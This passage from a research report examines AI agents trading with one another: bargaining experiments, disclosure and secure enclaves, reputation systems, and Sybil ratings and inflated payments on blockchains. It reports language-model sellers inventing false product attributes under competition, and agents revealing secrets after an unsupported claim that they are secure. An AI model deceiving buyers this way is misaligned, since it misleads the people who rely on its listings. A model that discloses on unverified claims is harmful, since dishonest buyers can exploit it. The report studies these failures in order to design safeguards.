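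The most successful model opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to close the deal. It captured the largest share of the gains and completed the most deals. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst on both measures as a buyer. Tough bargaining did not seem to reduce the number of trades, but this probably depends on having softer opponents. If every principal switched to the toughest model, more negotiations might fail because each agent is waiting for the other to concede.

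General-purpose models also accepted deals at a loss and failed to walk away when no price could suit both sides. Bergemann and colleagues blame training that rewards agreeableness. When they trained two smaller models, imitating good negotiations roughly doubled the models' share of the gains but led to fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but reduced that share, because the reward did not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance. Ordinary code that blocks any price beyond the principal's limit would prevent the worst of these errors, whatever the model does.

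Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agent bargaining with real goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls. In December 2025, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee then had an agent with a $100 budget, which posted listings and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting anyone. The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus runs, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

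Participants with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle fetched $65 with Opus selling and $38 with Haiku, although the buyer was the same. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. (Which trades went ahead was not random, so the price gaps may partly reflect Opus finding better opportunities.)

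Participants hardly noticed a difference between deals made by Opus and by Haiku, rating them 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Before learning which model had represented them, they also ranked their results from the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. The sample is too small to show whether participants saw no difference or a slight one. But they could compare four outcomes side by side, which a real principal never can. A principal may therefore find it as hard to judge the quality of its own agent as the quality of the seller's work.

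Project Deal did not measure how many worthwhile trades the agents missed, so it does not show how close they came to the theoretical limit.

### When silence counts as bad news

Valuations are hard to prove, but a seller can prove some facts about quality, for example with a test result signed by an independent evaluator. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers can prove such facts, buyers can often learn them even if no rule requires disclosure.

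Suppose sellers' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each seller can show a genuine result for free. If all sellers stay silent, buyers assume the average, 50%, so every seller above 50% does better by showing its result. The remaining silent sellers average 25%, so those above 25% show theirs too. This continues until every seller except the very worst gains by showing its result, so buyers are right to treat silence as a bad sign. An institution would then only have to make results checkable and keep out forgeries.

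The argument, known as unravelling, holds only under several conditions. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews the ways it fails. It can fail when buyers don't know whether a seller has any evidence. If half of all sellers never ran the test, a seller with a poor result can stay silent and look like one of them. With success rates again spread evenly, buyers end up assuming that a silent seller has a success rate of about 41%, and every tested seller with a lower rate stays silent. As testing gets cheaper, "we never tested it" becomes a less convincing excuse, which should help buyers of AI services. Unravelling can also fail when disclosure costs money, because sellers stay silent if disclosing their results would bring in less than the cost.

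Proving one fact may also require revealing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors verify its army's strength, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The country may refuse to admit them, and the war goes ahead. A seller agent has a similar problem if the logs that prove it took care also contain other customers' contracts.

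Unravelling also fails when the other side would use the information to take all the profit. If the seller sets the price, it will charge 0.9 to a buyer that proves it values a summary at 0.9, and 0.3 to a buyer that proves a value of 0.3. Neither buyer gains by disclosing, so the seller can't infer a buyer's value from its silence. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds a wide range of possible outcomes in cases like this, including some where the side with evidence is worse off than if it had none. Better tools for proof will therefore not always help the agents that use them.

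### Arrow's paradox

When the product is information, even an eager seller has difficulty disclosing it. A buyer cannot tell what the information is worth before seeing it, and has no need to pay after seeing it. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this paradox in the 1960s. It applies to much of what agents might sell one another, including research findings, software fixes and the contract summary.

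*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the disclosure problem. An inventor has an idea worth 10 if an investor backs it and 4 if the inventor develops it alone. Once the inventor reveals any part of the idea, the investor can take that part without paying. The inventor therefore reveals nothing and develops the idea alone, losing the 6 that the investor's backing would have added. Patents and non-disclosure agreements are meant to prevent this kind of misuse, but the inventor has to discover it and prove it in court.

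Software offers several new ways to let a buyer judge information without keeping it, and they require trust in different things.

### Proving a single fact

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A seller first publishes a kind of digital seal that fixes the content of its secret without showing it. The seller then computes a proof that the sealed content has some property, for example that a program answers at least 90 of 100 agreed test questions correctly. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the program.

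The buyer has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, but not the seller. It also has to ask for the right fact. Stephenson and colleagues imagine someone who wants a forklift, receives proof that the item can lift 10,000 pounds, and finds after paying that it is an elephant. A buyer that cannot see the item has to think of every question in advance, and each proof takes a lot of computation. The answers can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, confirmation that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had worked would have helped rival programmes even without details.

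A proof is also only as reliable as its inputs. It can show that a signed log records three passes over a contract, but if the seller wrote the log, the proof adds little evidence that those passes took place. And a proof about a program that exists today is no evidence that the seller will use that program tomorrow.

### Bargaining inside a secure enclave

Stephenson and colleagues prefer to use a secure enclave, where an agent can see everything but nothing can leak out. The enclave produces a proof, called an attestation, of which program it ran. They call their scheme NDAI, a pun on NDA (non-disclosure agreement).

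Both sides first approve the program that will run in the enclave. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the whole idea. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, and the two bargain over a price. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor. If either declines, the enclave deletes everything. In the example above, the agents split the extra 6 evenly, so the inventor receives 7 and the investor keeps 3. Both do better than they would without the enclave, and the inventor has no reason to hold anything back.

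A secure enclave protects a secret only if breaking into it costs more than the secret is worth. Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to read it. If each break-in has an independent chance p of being noticed and a provider that is caught loses C, the scheme protects secrets worth up to kC(1 − (1 − p)^k)/(1 − p)^k. If p is one half and C is 100, one provider can protect a secret worth 100, and three can protect one worth 2,100. But if the three use the same chip with the same flaw, one undetected attack may open them all, and the real limit is much closer to 100. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that real enclaves have had such vulnerabilities.

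The principals also have to trust their agents' judgement. An agent may overpay for a worthless idea, though a budget cap limits the loss. In the model, where ideas are worth between 0 and 1, the investor still profits on average when pricing errors are up to 0.6 with a cap, or up to 0.4 without one. The deletion that protects the inventor also removes the record that would explain a failed negotiation.

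Enclaves can also help with hidden effort. If the seller of a summary runs its whole process in an enclave, the attestation can show that the large model made three passes over the contract. It cannot show that the summary is correct, or that the seller will use the enclave for the next order.

Another difficulty is that a language model cannot detect what hardware it runs on and has to rely on the text it is given. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to answer an investor's questions about an invention, 2,000 times in total, and used another model to score how much they revealed on a scale from 0 to 1.

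| What the seller's agent read | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No secure enclave | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was in an enclave | 0.45 |
| The statement and a passed attestation | 0.47 |
| The statement and a failed attestation | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. A passed one raised disclosure in seven models and lowered it in three, including GPT-4o, whose score fell by 0.53. On average, most of the increase came from the unsupported statement that the agents were safe, so a dishonest buyer could get many of them to disclose more simply by making that claim. The attestations were simulated, and greater disclosure may not reflect greater perceived security, but the result is a good reason not to let the model decide whether to disclose. Ordinary code can check the attestation and release the secret only if it passes.

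### Buyers that forget

A software agent can read information before deciding whether to buy it, then delete what it doesn't buy, which a person can't do. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market built on this difference. A buyer agent posts a question and a budget, and seller agents reply with complete passages from research papers, each with a price. The buyer reads the passages and pays for the ones it wants. The marketplace then erases the rest from the buyer's memory, so only the purchased passages can contribute to its answer.

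For each test question, one passage was known to contain the answer. When agents could read passages before buying, instead of seeing only titles, they bought only that passage more often, by 17 percentage points for GPT-4, 18 for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5. In the full market, agents that could inspect passages also produced better answers for the same money. Without inspection, spending more than $50 did not improve answers further. These models are several generations old, and newer ones would presumably judge the passages better.

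The seller's protection depends entirely on whoever controls the buyer agent's memory. In the simulation, the marketplace controls it, but a firm that runs its own agent could secretly save a copy of what it reads, so in practice the agent would have to run on a trusted platform or in an enclave. Some information also leaks through purchases. An agent might read an expensive report, learn from it which cheaper source has the same answer, and buy that instead. Inspection helps only if the agent can judge what it reads, so it does little for a credence service such as the contract summary.

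The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, wants agents to be able to make such arrangements without an intermediary platform. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026) lists verifiable forgetting among its goals, so that a lender, for example, could prove that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after making a decision. In the thesis written for the agency, Obadia (2026) considers secure hardware practical today but with weaker guarantees than cryptography, which is still too slow for many uses. The thesis therefore recommends hardware where little is at stake, and cryptography where the stakes are high and the computation is small or the delay acceptable. The research programme has nearly £50 million and plans a physical test site where agents will run organisations in a small economy. It has not yet shown that agents can choose and combine these tools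 safely.

### Disclosure on condition

These methods all protect information that is for sale. DiGiovanni and Clifton address information that would weaken its holder's bargaining position if revealed, such as a buyer's willingness to pay a high price. They propose that each side reveal its private information only if the other has already committed not to exploit it.

As in Tennenholtz's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each principal submits a program that can examine the other's. In a price negotiation, a program might reveal its principal's limit only if the other program will do the same and then trade at the midpoint. Otherwise it reveals nothing and refuses to trade. If the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's cost is 0.4, both programs disclose and the sale takes place at 0.5, whereas the best ordinary procedure would have produced no sale. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents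 with these abilities can reach any efficient outcome that leaves each side at least as well off as it would be if the other refused to cooperate. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's result because these agents can verify each other's valuations and commit themselves before they disclose.

Two such programs could simulate each other forever. To prevent this, each program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and a shared random signal makes both do so at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1%, the expected gain is at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

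Each side has to trust that the program it examined is the one that will act, and that showing its own program will not reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both agents in a sealed environment where they can read each other but report only the agreed results. They say that current AI systems lack the necessary transparency, and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical.

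The proof also assumes that a program can disclose only the truth. This is reasonable for a test result or a bank balance, but a principal can write down any price limit it chooses and may not write down its intentions at all. For example, a seller that plans to leave the market next month has little reason to take care over its last orders, but it may not have told its agent about the plan.

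## Reputation and the reliability of ratings

Reputation is a record of past work that later buyers can see. It gives a seller a reason to work carefully only if the seller expects enough future business. The record also has to be true, but on the blockchains where AI agents already rate each other, most of it appears to be machine-made.

### Informing buyers and deterring cheats

Buyers can learn about hidden quality from ratings. If a seller's software drops clauses from long contracts, later customers learn this from the first customers' complaints. Ratings can also discourage sellers from cutting effort that buyers can't see. A seller that is able to write careful summaries does so because it would lose orders if it wrote careless ones.

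Informing buyers about quality and deterring sellers from cheating make different demands on a rating system. Information about quality is useful even for a seller's last order, as long as the software has not changed. Deterrence can work on a seller whose ability nobody doubts, but it stops working once a bad rating can no longer hurt the seller. A rule that helps with one job may hurt the other. If a platform gives little weight to old ratings, the score keeps up with software that changes every month, but cheating soon stops affecting a seller's score.

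### How much future business is enough

At a price of 6, a seller makes 2 on a careful summary and 5 on a careless one. Suppose one careless job ends its business for good. Let d, the discount factor, be what a profit of 1 on the next order is worth today, allowing for the wait and for the chance that no next order comes. A seller that always takes care earns 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d). A careless seller earns 5 once. Taking care is at least as profitable if 2/(1 − d) is at least 5, which means d must be at least 0.6. For agents that trade many times a day, the wait hardly matters, and d is roughly the probability of another order.

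This threshold is low, but it depends on the price. At a price p, a careful seller makes p − 4 and a careless one p − 1, so d must be at least 3/(p − 1). At a price of 5, the minimum is 0.75. At a price of 4, where competition has eliminated the profit from careful work, the minimum is 1, and no seller is patient enough. Klein and Leffler (1981) proved a general version of this in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. Even if every buyer hears about every fraud at once, firms will cheat at the competitive price because they lose nothing when their customers leave. Buyers must pay more than cost to make honesty worthwhile, so buyer agents that always pick the cheapest seller may remove the margin that keeps sellers careful.

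Klein and Leffler also assume that a firm caught cheating cannot come back under a new name, which is much harder to guarantee for software. The condition can fail in several other ways too.

Reputation can fail to prevent cheating when both sides know which order will be the last. If that is the tenth order, the seller will cheat on it, so the buyer won't place it. The seller then has no future order to lose by cheating on the ninth, so the buyer won't place that one either, and the same reasoning applies to every order back to the first. Trade can survive if neither side knows which order will be the last.

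Slow ratings raise the threshold. If a seller fills k orders before the first bad rating appears, it can cheat on all of them, and care is more profitable than cheating only if d^k is at least 0.6. That requires d to be at least 0.95 for ten orders and at least 0.9995 for 1,000, so in the second case each order must have less than about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being the last. Klein and Leffler's result holds only if a cheating firm does not expand its output too much before customers find out (by no more than 20 times, at an interest rate of 5% per period). That was a mild condition for manufacturers in 1981, but a software seller can start more copies in minutes.

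Noisy ratings can make deterrence fail completely. Suppose a careless summary gets a bad rating with probability a and a careful one with probability b, and any bad rating ends the business. Care is then more profitable than carelessness if d is at least 3/(3 + 2a − 5b). If buyers catch 20% of careless summaries and never blame a careful one, d has to be at least 0.88. If they also wrongly blame 5% of careful summaries, the threshold rises to 0.95. At 8% it reaches 1, because careful sellers lose their business by bad luck so often that they have too little future income to protect. Buyers can do better by waiting for a pattern of bad ratings before they leave, but a careless seller keeps making 5 per order while they wait.

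Finally, buyers may not punish sellers for bad ratings. If a bad rating loses the seller only half of its later orders, d has to be at least 0.75, and if it loses the seller a tenth of them, d has to be at least 0.94. If buyers ignore ratings, no value of d is enough. AI buyers may do this, since those in Erlei and Meub's repeated markets kept ordering after sellers had left their problems unsolved.

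### Punishment by strangers

In a large market, a cheated buyer may never meet the same seller again, so other buyers have to punish the seller. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied groups whose members keep changing partners and found two ways such punishment can work.

In the first case, members know only their own past dealings. Anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating others, so the cheating spreads until it reaches the member who began it. Fear of this collapse keeps everyone honest. The result is remarkable, but it is a poor design for a market of AI agents because a single faulty program could set off the collapse.

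Suppose each member of a group carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes with the member's conduct according to fixed rules. Strangers can then treat a cheat differently from an honest trader, and the group can sustain any mutually beneficial arrangement. A public rating is such a label. The proof of this result assumes that labels change when they should, but in a real market someone has to report what happened.

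### Why anyone would rate honestly

An honest rating costs the buyer money and mostly benefits others. Suppose a proper check of a contract summary costs the buying company 4, and the resulting rating would save each of a hundred later buyers 1. The company would pay for the check but receive none of the 100 in savings. Most buyers will presumably skip the rating or base it on how professional the summary looks.

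Some raters also have reasons to lie. A buyer can threaten a bad rating to get a refund, a seller can offer a discount in return for praise, and a rival can pose as an unhappy customer. Paying for ratings produces more of them without making them more accurate. A common remedy is to pay raters only when their scores match those of other raters. This could work badly among AI agents, because buyer agents that run on the same model may make the same mistakes.

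### Penalties based only on complaints

A platform that never learns the truth about a sale may still receive complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace where the sellers are language models that write product listings and can invent attributes such as "organic". Telling them to be honest did not help much. Under competitive pressure, four models from 2024 and 2025 still invented between 63% and 80% of the attributes they added.

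In the simulation, misled buyers sometimes complain, and satisfied buyers complain by mistake about 5% of the time. The platform sees only a seller's total complaint rate. It ignores rates up to 7.5%, so ordinary bad luck costs an honest seller nothing. Above that, the seller's rating r, which runs from 0 to 1, drops by

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075),

where c sets the overall severity. The penalty grows with the rating because buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each of its lies produces fewer complaints. For the same complaint rate, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating near zero.

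Yang and colleagues tested this rule in markets of 30 merchants. Honest sellers kept all their sales under it, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under a standard method that averages a seller's whole history. With all four models, the new rule also led to the smallest combined loss to misled buyers and honest sellers.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by steering them to other merchants. By itself, it barely changed what the merchants wrote, apparently because the models did not connect falling sales with their own false claims. They made fewer false claims only when the software added a note after each drop in their rating, prompting them to reconsider their latest changes. When the note also stayed in memory, the share of invented attributes fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models with the highest shares, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. So a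 correct incentive may not be enough for sellers that don't work out what it implies. The seller's principal controls the prompt that contains the note and could leave it out, but a principal that wants to protect its sales would have some reason to include it.

The rule stops working when misled buyers complain only slightly more often than satisfied ones. If 5% of satisfied buyers complain, the rule works only if more than 7.5% of misled buyers do, and near that limit a careful liar can stay below the threshold. Contract summaries could easily fall into this range, because customers may take months to discover an omission. The simulation gives complaints fixed probabilities, so it does not cover rivals who file false complaints or sellers who pay customers to keep quiet.

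### A simulated job market with truthful ratings

In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) studied truthful ratings in a simulated market called AI-Work. Each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve a skill. Skill is hidden, but everyone can see each agent's reputation for each type of job. The platform chooses among bids with some randomness, using a score weighted 60% on reputation and 40% on price.

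An agent's reputation is roughly its average performance, with recent jobs counting more. In one standard setting, each new job reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 15%. If the formula starts newcomers at 0.5, one completely failed job would lower the reputation of an agent with a long perfect record from 0.93 to 0.80. The agent could restore its score with the platform by cutting its price by about 20%, and ten more perfect jobs would bring its reputation back to 0.91. This system tracks current skill well, but it would do little to deter a seller that can choose to do a job badly. Agents in AI-Work can't choose this because their performance depends only on skill, so the experiment tests ratings as a source of information and not as a deterrent.

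In a market where eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies over 100 rounds, a good reputation did not bring in much business by itself. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share, 15%, and its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 came second with 14.2%, although its average reputation was only 2.8 out of 5. One of the fixed strategies had a reputation of 3.33, almost the highest in the market, but won 5.2%.

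Software can also take many jobs at once, so the best-rated agents can take most of the work. In separate runs with 100 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (one agent has everything), was 0.70 when there was only one type of job. It fell to 0.24 with 64 types of job and a separate reputation for each.

Publishing the previous round's winning prices lowered the average winning bid from 71% to 61% of the budget, and agents generally trained less. This fits Klein and Leffler's argument that quality depends on a profit margin worth protecting. Tying pay to performance roughly doubled clients' average benefit, from 0.31 to 0.66. Both effects appeared under every variant of the rules Chiu and colleagues tried. However, every rating came from the agent's true performance score, and nobody could forge ratings.

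### Ratings on three blockchains

ERC-8004, the standard that gives agents public identifiers and ratings on a blockchain, shows what happens when almost anyone can write a rating. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base, from the standard's launch in early 2026 to May 13. They found 173,473 registered agents. (By October, blockchain markets had more than 550,000 agent identities, according to Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*.)

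| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
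| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no descriptive file, and one transaction registered 182 agents. On BNB Smart Chain, tens of thousands of agents share one description of a trading agent. The second row counts every service that a valid file declares, whether or not it responds, although the paper's abstract calls these services "live". The share of working agents is therefore probably even lower.

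The ratings do not share a scale. The contract accepts any number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, and people have used the field for scores out of 5, scores out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. The built-in summary function takes a plain average, so one extreme entry can determine the result. The most-rated agent has 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero. Limiting scores to a 100-point scale would stop this attack, but the typical agent would still need only one extra perfect score to get above 90.

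Each rating costs a fraction of a cent on two of the chains and about five cents on Ethereum. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a rating that could change its standing. The contract prevents an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can get around this by using a new wallet.

The standard's designers warn against using the raw average of ratings. They expect buyers to choose which reviewers to count, and they expect services that rate the reviewers to appear. Xiong and colleagues found that these services do not exist yet. They did not test whether false ratings had led anyone to lose money.

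### How the flagging worked and where it could err

A new wallet on these blockchains needs a little of the local currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet back to whoever first sent it that currency, then to whoever first funded that sender, and so on to a root. They flagged reviewers that shared a root with others, even when the reviewers were on different chains.

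This rule can flag innocent people. Exchanges pay withdrawals from ordinary wallets, so two strangers who bought their currency at the same exchange can share a first funder. A company that hosts agents for many customers may fund all their wallets from one account. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders, but that does not remove either case. The rule can also miss cheats, since an attacker can fund each wallet from a different source or through a smart contract. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave a perfect score to ten agents, and all but one of the wallets then became inactive.

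The largest groups behave in ways that are unlikely to be innocent. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. The evidence against flagged reviewers in small groups is much weaker. The percentages in the table are best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt. The true share of Sybils could be lower or higher.

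Among Ethereum agents that also had other ratings, flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points, but on BNB Smart Chain they lowered it by 9. Much of the flagged activity looks more like automated filling of the registry, perhaps to make it seem busy, than praise that sellers ordered for themselves.

### Payments that may not be trade

Payments might be a better record of which agents people use, since ratings are easy to fake. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on x402, the standard for paying a web server in the same exchange as the request. They counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, between September 17, 2025 and June 23, 2026, and sorted them by what the blockchain could prove about the two parties.

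| | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% | $23.9 million |
| Internal to a linked cluster | 63.8% | 16.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | 29.1% | $12.8 million |

A payment counts as fictitious if a wallet pays itself or if the payment is made within a group of wallets that no money ever leaves. Three wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and then stopped within two seconds of each other.

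In an internal payment, both wallets belong to one cluster, linked by a shared funder or matching address patterns, but some money leaves the cluster. In the largest of these clusters, a funder supplied 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to one central wallet. That wallet sent 98% of the money back to the funder. Ling and colleagues do not call such payments fake, because a company that holds its customers' funds could produce a similar pattern while serving real demand. They stress that common funding alone does not prove common control, and the same caution applies to the flagged reviewers on ERC-8004. When they drop every cluster supported by only one kind of evidence, fictitious and internal payments still make up 72% of the total, down from 85%.

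The remaining payments go to recipients outside any cluster the analysis could identify. Each payer and recipient may be independent, or the analysis may have missed a link between them.

From these groups, Ling and colleagues derive two limits on independent trade. The upper limit, $20.3 million, counts everything that is not provably fictitious. Independent trade would be that large only if every internal payment reflected a real outside customer and every unattributed payment was genuine. The lower limit, $187,861, counts only unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. It leaves out private services, which may be real. Independent trade could still be lower, since a seller could have paid its own listed service from a wallet that nobody has linked to it. The upper limit is more than 100 times the lower one, or about $72,000 a day against $670, and the blockchain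 record cannot narrow the gap.

Inflating a service's payment count costs little because the facilitators that submit payments to the blockchain cover the network fees, which came to only about $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments. It can also be profitable, since public rankings order services by number of payments. The number of payments fell sharply on January 1, 2026, the day the largest facilitator introduced a charge. Some large clusters were also winding down around then, so the charge may not explain all of the fall.

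### Tying ratings to payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a verified payment to the agent being rated. This would remove most of today's ratings. On Base, 94% of reviewers had never made the kind of payment x402 uses. Letting reviewers attach a payment reference does nothing if nobody checks it, and nobody does. The reviewers behind the few Base ratings that claim a payment are flagged as often as other reviewers.

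Even checking for a real payment behind each rating would be a weak obstacle, because an attacker can pay its own agent and get the money back. The operator behind the 31.6 million internal payments gave up only about $6,900 of its capital, or roughly a fiftieth of a cent per payment. If an attacker also had to pay the network fees, a rating on Base would cost around half a cent with a real payment behind it, twice as much as without one.

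Faking ratings is expensive only if some of the money spent on fake sales does not return to the seller. Suppose a platform keeps 5% of each sale. A fake sale of a contract summary at 6 then costs the seller 0.3, so the extra 3 earned from one careless job pays for ten fake ratings. Faking would stop being worthwhile only if the fee were much higher or the ratings much less valuable, and honest sellers would pay the higher fee too.

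Calculating scores more carefully helps a little. Xiong and colleagues suggest fixed rating scales, a limit on each reviewer's influence (one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times) and a median in place of the average. An attacker must control about half of the ratings to move a median at will. That might be enough protection on Ethereum, but on the other two chains flagged reviewers already supply more than 90% of ratings.

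### Trust-weighted scores and limits on exposure

A buyer can also weight reviewers by how they are connected to parties it already trusts. It gives some weight to reviewers whom those parties trust, and ignores anyone it can't reach through such links. Fake identities (Sybils) that praise each other then count for nothing, however many there are, unless someone in the trusted group vouches for one of them. Honest newcomers are also hard to reach this way, so their reviews may be ignored too.

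AgentValve applies this idea to payments. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others, and a payment goes through only if a chain of unused trust connects buyer and seller. Suppose the company trusts its accountants' agent for 50, and that agent trusts the summary seller for 12. At a price of 6, the company can have two summaries on order at once. Each payment reserves trust along the chain. A good rating releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link of 6 from company to seller, a neutral rating only releases it, and a bad rating destroys it.

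If the seller creates 10,000 Sybils, they still share the same 12, because all trust in them has to pass through that one link. In general, honest buyers cannot lose more at any one moment than the total trust that honest agents have extended to dishonest ones. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in tests with up to 10,000 Sybils, whereas policies that added up everyone's ratings allowed losses to grow in proportion to the number of identities. A new seller can buy its first trust for a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of that trust, so it cannot gain trust by creating more identities without paying for it.

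An attacker could use bad ratings to do harm, since each one destroys trust between honest agents along the chain. AgentValve limits this by capping the length of chains and by making buyers earn their place through payments to honest sellers. With a maximum of six links, each unit an attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most 5 units of trust between honest agents. The attacker may receive useful services or a refund for that money, so the net cost of the attack could be much lower.

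Trust is scarce in practice. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions in 2026 and tried 100 payments between them. 44 failed because the network did not contain enough trust by any route, and stricter limits on the length and number of chains blocked more. In larger artificial networks, where every agent trusted six others, nearly all payments went through. The simplest payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 in network fees on Ethereum. That is reasonable for a $6 summary but not for a typical x402 purchase, since the average payment on Base was about 32 cents.

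AgentValve limits the loss at any one moment, but losses can add up over time. A seller that earns good ratings also earns more trust, which it could later exploit all at once. If the buyer gives no rating before the deadline, the system treats the result as neutral and restores the trust. A company that discovers the missing renewal clause months later will have missed that deadline, and in the meantime the seller can keep selling careless summaries under the same limit.

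## Persistent identity and the cost of starting over

The threat of a bad rating deters a seller from cheating only if the seller would lose something by switching to a new identity. Someone also has to decide when an agent counts as having started over, which is harder for software than for people.

### What counts as the same agent

A seller agent has a model, a prompt, a set of tools, an identifier, a key that controls the identifier, and an owner. Any of these can change while the rest stay the same. After a change, one could call it the same agent if it runs the same program (model, prompt and tools together), has the same identifier, or acts for the same principal, but these tests often give different answers.

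| | Same program? | Same identifier? | Same principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner upgrades the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| The owner sells the account | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| A thief steals the key | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| A cheat returns under a new name | Yes | No | Yes |
| A thousand copies share one record | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right test of identity depends on what the buyer wants from the record. To predict whether a summary will be complete, a buyer needs results from the same program, so it should test again after an upgrade. Deterrence works on the principal, who keeps the profit from careless work. A firm that cheated its customers in March is the same firm after it upgrades its model in April. If an owner sells an account along with its software, the old test results still hold, but the evidence of honesty is about the previous owner.

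The thousand copies pass all three tests but still cause trouble. Pooling their results makes sense and strengthens deterrence. A careless job brings in an extra 3 and, with a discount factor d of 0.9, costs 18 in later profit if it ends the business. If a thousand copies share one record, a careless job by any of them costs the owner 18,000. But the owner can have every copy cheat at once, which brings in 3,000 against that 18,000 loss, the same trade-off a single seller faces. An accidental failure by one copy also ruins the record of the other 999.

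Current standards mostly track the identifier. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) call this protocol identity, as opposed to economic identity, which leads to someone who bears the consequences. They note that ERC-8004 provides only protocol identity. Chan and colleagues suggest an ID for each running instance, which could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, though they warn that IDs can be stolen. It would probably make sense to keep separate records of test results for each version of the program and conduct for each principal. Test results can lapse with every upgrade, but the conduct record should not, because a cheat would want to lose it.

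### Why honest newcomers pay

Suppose buyers can't tell a new seller from a cheat that has changed its name, so they refuse to deal with any name for its first n rounds. At d = 0.9, a seller that always takes care earns 2 per round, worth 20 in total. A seller that cheats, changes its name, waits n rounds and cheats again earns 5 every n + 1 rounds, worth 5/(1 − 0.9^(n+1)). That is 50 with no wait, 26.3 with a one-round wait and 18.5 with a two-round wait, so honesty is more profitable if the wait is at least two rounds.

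An honest newcomer has to sit out the same two rounds, which reduces the value of its business from 20 to 16.2. Buyers also lose 4 for each summary they would otherwise have ordered from a careful newcomer. If names were permanent, buyers could impose the two idle rounds only on known cheats and let newcomers start at once.

Friedman and Resnick prove in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (1999) that no convention can avoid this loss. In their model, a large population meets in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone can look up the history of every name, and anyone can take a new name for free. Some players leave each round and new ones replace them. Players occasionally make mistakes.

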